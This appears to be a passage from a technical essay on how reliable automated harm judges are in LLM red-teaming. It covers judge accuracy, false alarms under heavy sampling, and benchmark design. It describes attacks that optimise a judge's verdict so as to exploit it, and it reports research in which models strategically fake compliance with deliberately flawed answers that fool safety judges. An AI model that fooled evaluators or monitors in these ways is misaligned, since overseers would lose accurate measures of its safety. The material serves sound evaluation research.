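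Measuring the final model takes fewer labels, as long as the missed harm isn't too rare. Suppose missed harm made up 1.5% of answers to harmful prompts in an earlier labeled sample, and training doubles it, about as large a rise as the rounded reward caused. People would have to label about 600 random answers from the trained model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The sample must come from the final model, since later training can change what the scorer misses.

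Human labels may still leave the amount of missed harm uncertain. In the audit by Lee, Moon and colleagues, only 13.3% of the answers that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged had a final human label of harmful. The held-out judges had therefore overstated missed harm by a factor of seven to nine. But the two annotators agreed little beyond chance (kappa 0.21), and they never both labelled the same confidently passed answer as harmful.

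## Automated red-teaming and the loss of agreement with human labels

The people who test a model can also create optimisation pressure. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harmful output it will produce. In automated red-teaming, a program runs thousands of attacks and a judge counts the successes. Searching for outputs the judge will flag turns up both real harm and the judge's false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from such attacks and found that automated judges agreed with them only slightly more often than a coin flip would.

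### How the outputs were chosen and labelled

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used plain requests and four kinds of attack, which differ in how far each uses a judge's verdict:

- Plain requests and two of the attacks don't use the verdict, according to the paper, although its description of one of these attacks mentions feedback from a safety judge.
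- One attack draws up to 10,000 outputs per request and selects the one a judge considers most likely to be harmful.
- One attack optimises the judge's verdict directly.

A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT then scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only outputs that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and an annotation company labelled the other 4,272. Ratings ran from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and an output rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful.

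By this standard, 1,437 outputs were harmful (22%) and 5,205 were harmless (78%). The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round. It also reports that each higher rating was given to fewer outputs, so ratings 3 to 5 can't account for more than 60% of the total. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the labelled outputs, although its scores were only 0.012 too high on average in Souly and colleagues' validation.

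### Four judges close to chance

Schwinn and colleagues compared the labels with the verdicts of four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They first balanced the data so that each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, which left 2,746 outputs. Three of the judges matched the labels on 51%, 54% and 59% of these, where random guessing would match about half. The HarmBench classifier, which caught 97% of harmful outputs in Gao's data, matched the labels on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests.

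Changing the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, because JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's outputs was only 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. It did worst on the attack that optimises the verdict directly and best on one that doesn't use the verdict, as one would expect if attacks learn to exploit judges. But Llama's answers to plain requests were also among the hardest to judge, so exploitation can't fully explain the poor performance.

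The judges' scores didn't correlate consistently with the 1-to-5 human ratings, and averaging the scores didn't produce a clear correlation. Averaging helps when judges make different mistakes, but these judges often made the same ones. Three judges' accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues also tested whether agreement among judges could replace human labels. If a share p of the judges flags an output, their measure of agreement is

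concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With four judges, concordance is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for three against one, and 0 for an even split. On several requests, the average concordance was close to 1, but the judges consistently disagreed with people.

The attacks didn't become clearly more effective as they ran. Human-rated harm stayed roughly flat, and judge scores didn't rise consistently. This differs from the over-optimisation curves for reward models, where true quality first improved and then declined.

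### False alarms add up over many samples

Evaluators usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags any of its outputs. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless output with probability f, and its errors are independent, it flags at least one of k harmless outputs with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

The table shows how quickly this grows.

| Harmless outputs per request | f = 1% | f = 0.01% |
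|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 5% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

These false alarms can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. One attack produces a single output per request, which is harmful for 30% of requests. Its measured success rate is

0.9 × 30% + 0.01 × 70% = 27.7%.

Another attack draws 500 outputs per request and produces at least one harmful output for only 10% of requests. Its measured success rate is over 99%, because nearly every request gets at least one false alarm.

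Schwinn and colleagues found a similar reversal. In one comparison, the attack that samples up to 10,000 outputs had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Gao also suggests this simple correction.

The effect is probably smaller than the table implies, because false alarms tend to cluster on certain requests. In the study, judge accuracy varied a lot between requests. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless outputs on one request in ten and none on the others, its average false-positive rate is 1%. With 100 harmless outputs per request, it would wrongly flag at least one output on about 10% of requests, compared with 63% if the error rate were 1% on every request.

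Multiplying by precision can also overcorrect, because an attack needs only one harmful output to succeed. At a precision of 22%, a request with one flagged output has a 22% chance of being a real success. With ten flagged outputs and independent errors, the chance is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92%. If the ten flags are either all correct or all wrong, the chance stays at 22%.

Even with a perfect judge, comparing two attacks can be unfair if one gets more attempts than the other. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which an attack with 392 outputs per request succeeded on 89% of requests and an attack with one output per request succeeded on 31%. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 samples will include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. When they sampled 50 answers to each plain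 request from Llama 2 7B, the judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of requests. An earlier survey had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on the same model, though with a different judge.

The same paper shows that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still bias the comparison between them. In its example, half of each system's outputs are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the expected attack success rates based on its labels are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting judge errors separately for each system and attack.

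An imperfect judge can still produce the same ranking as human labels. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, checked its judge against 250 human labels from four experimental conditions. The sample covered the whole range of scores but included extra outputs near the threshold, so the researchers weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. The judge agreed with the human label on 80% of outputs. Using human labels instead would have changed the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points without reversing the paper's main comparisons.

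### What labels above 0.5 leave out

The choice of outputs also lowers the judges' apparent accuracy in Schwinn and colleagues' study. Refusals are easy to recognise, but most score below 0.5 and so were not labelled, which leaves mainly the difficult outputs. Statisticians call this range restriction. Selecting cases by a score narrows the range of that score and of anything correlated with it, which usually makes correlations weaker among the selected cases than in the whole population.

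Suppose that an attack produces 1,000 outputs. Of these, 900 are plain refusals, 78 are harmless answers that sound harmful, and 22 are harmful. A judge gives every refusal a low score but can't distinguish the other two groups at all. A randomly chosen harmful output outscores a refusal every time and a harmful-sounding answer half the time, so the AUROC over all the outputs is

(900 × 1 + 78 × 0.5) / 978 = 0.96.

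Among the 100 outputs that aren't refusals, the AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC could therefore be near chance in the study and still be high across all the outputs the attacks produced.

The flat trend in human-rated harm could have the same cause. Suppose that StrongREJECT flags 10 of 1,000 outputs early in an attack, of which two are harmful, and 500 of 1,000 later, of which 100 are harmful. The share of flagged outputs that are harmful stays at 20%, but harmful outputs have become 50 times as common. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that their filter probably removed many refusals from the early stages, which would make the attacks look more harmful at the start.

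Refusals don't explain the whole gap between this study and others. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of labelled answers. The HarmBench classifier judged 88.3% of the first set correctly, which included refusals. The second set contained 330 answers, none of them refusals, and 22% were harmful, the same share as in Schwinn and colleagues' data. StrongREJECT's rubric judged 93.0% of these answers correctly. That accuracy and its F1 of 85.0% imply a recall of about 89%, a false-positive rate of about 6% and a precision of about 81%.

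Precision could fall from 81% to 22% simply because harmful outputs are rarer before filtering. With the error rates implied by Mu's results, StrongREJECT would have a precision of 22% if about 1.8% of the unfiltered outputs were harmful. The two studies also used different versions of StrongREJECT and different models. These differences could explain the many false alarms, but not why four other judges did so badly on the flagged outputs. Those judges may have done badly because harmless outputs that mislead one scorer tend to mislead the others too. Mu's results may be somewhat favourable, since the developers of two of the judges created the two datasets.

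The study does not measure how often StrongREJECT misses harm, because nobody labelled the outputs that scored 0.5 or less. Schwinn and colleagues considered labelling these too inefficient, as most would be refusals.

The results therefore undermine comparisons of attack success more than they undermine upper bounds on failure. About 78 of every 100 flagged outputs were harmless, so the flagged share overstates the true share of harmful outputs unless the scorer misses more than 78 harmful outputs for every 100 it flags. This could happen if most outputs score low. For example, if StrongREJECT flags 1% of all outputs, the flagged share would be too low if more than about 0.8% of the rest were harmful.

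*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, compared each of its two judges with human labels on equal numbers of predicted successes and failures. The judges agreed with people on 94% and 98% of cases, and every error was a false alarm. These judges assessed what an agent had done, which is easier to verify than whether a text is dangerous.

### Intent to comply and usable harm

Schwinn and colleagues told annotators to judge a model's intent and compliance, not whether its answer was correct, so an answer with malicious code that wouldn't run could count as harmful. Under a standard based on usable harm, the same answer would be harmless, and a judge that flagged it would have produced a false positive.

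The choice of standard matters more for models that deliberately give useless answers. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) asked over 80 models whether they would refuse harmful requests, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a fake answer. Some models often chose to pretend, and this preference varied widely even among models from the same developer.

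To test judges, Panfilov and colleagues then instructed the models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate errors. They removed refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight judges, including StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier and WildGuard. All eight classified some of these fake answers as harmful, and they made this mistake more often with answers from more capable models. The original Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attribute to how little it flags, so it would also miss a lot of real harm.

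They had more success with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to recognise dishonest statements. In three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged over 99% of the fake answers and less than 5% of ordinary ones. They also tested the probes on maths problems reworded to sound harmful, where they could check each answer. The probes separated deliberately wrong answers from correct ones well in the larger models but poorly in most of the smaller ones.

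A probe for dishonesty doesn't directly measure harm, because a model that tries to give false instructions may still include a correct and dangerous step. The study also doesn't establish how often models fake compliance in ordinary use, because it either offered them the option or instructed them to do it.

The table shows how the two standards classify different kinds of answer, assuming that annotators see only the text.

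| Answer | Label for apparent compliance | Label for usable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete instructions | Harmful | Harmful |
| A sincere attempt that wouldn't work | Harmful | Harmless |
| Instructions with deliberate errors | Harmful | Harmless |
| An evasive answer that reveals a crucial step | Harmless | Harmful |

Suppose 100 requests produce 20 answers of the first kind, 15 of the second, 10 of the third and 2 of the fourth, and the rest are refusals. The failure rate is 45% if we count apparent compliance and 22% if we count usable harm. In this example, an upper bound on apparent compliance also holds for usable harm, but only because evasive answers with a dangerous step are rarer than useless ones. The ratio between the two rates can also change between models, for instance if a new version produces more fake answers.

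A developer testing whether a model's safeguards work has good reason to label whether the model complied, because a model that tries to help but gets the chemistry wrong may get it right after the next upgrade. An evaluator estimating the damage users could do has to label whether the output is usable for harm, which takes expert knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues point out that neither non-experts nor weaker models can verify a chemical recipe from a frontier model.

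### Requiring several flags or using easier requests

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. For the attack that samples thousands of outputs, a single flag gave very little confidence that the model had produced anything harmful. The chance that at least one flagged output was truly harmful rose with more flagged outputs, but this attack needed many more of them than the others did.

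Requiring more flags per request helps only if the evaluator also limits the number of samples. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a request with 100 harmless outputs gets five or more false alarms only 0.3% of the time. This rises to 56% with 500 harmless outputs and is almost certain with 10,000. Having people read the flagged outputs avoids this problem and takes far fewer labels than reading every output, but it doesn't measure how many harmful outputs weren't flagged.

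The second proposal is to use requests that are easier to judge. Schwinn and colleagues ranked the 100 requests by how accurate the judges had been on them and kept the best 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. The judges' average accuracy rose to 70%, from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a figure caption. They also collected 971 outputs that at most one judge classified correctly, for developers to test new judges on.

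The gain from ReliableBench is probably smaller on new outputs, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. If the judges' true accuracy were 57% on every request, and chance made the measured accuracy vary between requests with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best 41 of 100 requests would still show an accuracy of about 62%. However, the easier requests stayed easier on average across models and attacks, which suggests at least some of the gain is real.

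Judges with 70% accuracy are still wrong about three outputs in ten. Choosing requests that are easy to judge also changes the mix of requests over which the failure rate is measured. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as Schwinn and colleagues suggest, a benchmark of easy-to-judge requests will contain less of it, and a model could produce more propaganda without its measured failure rate changing much.
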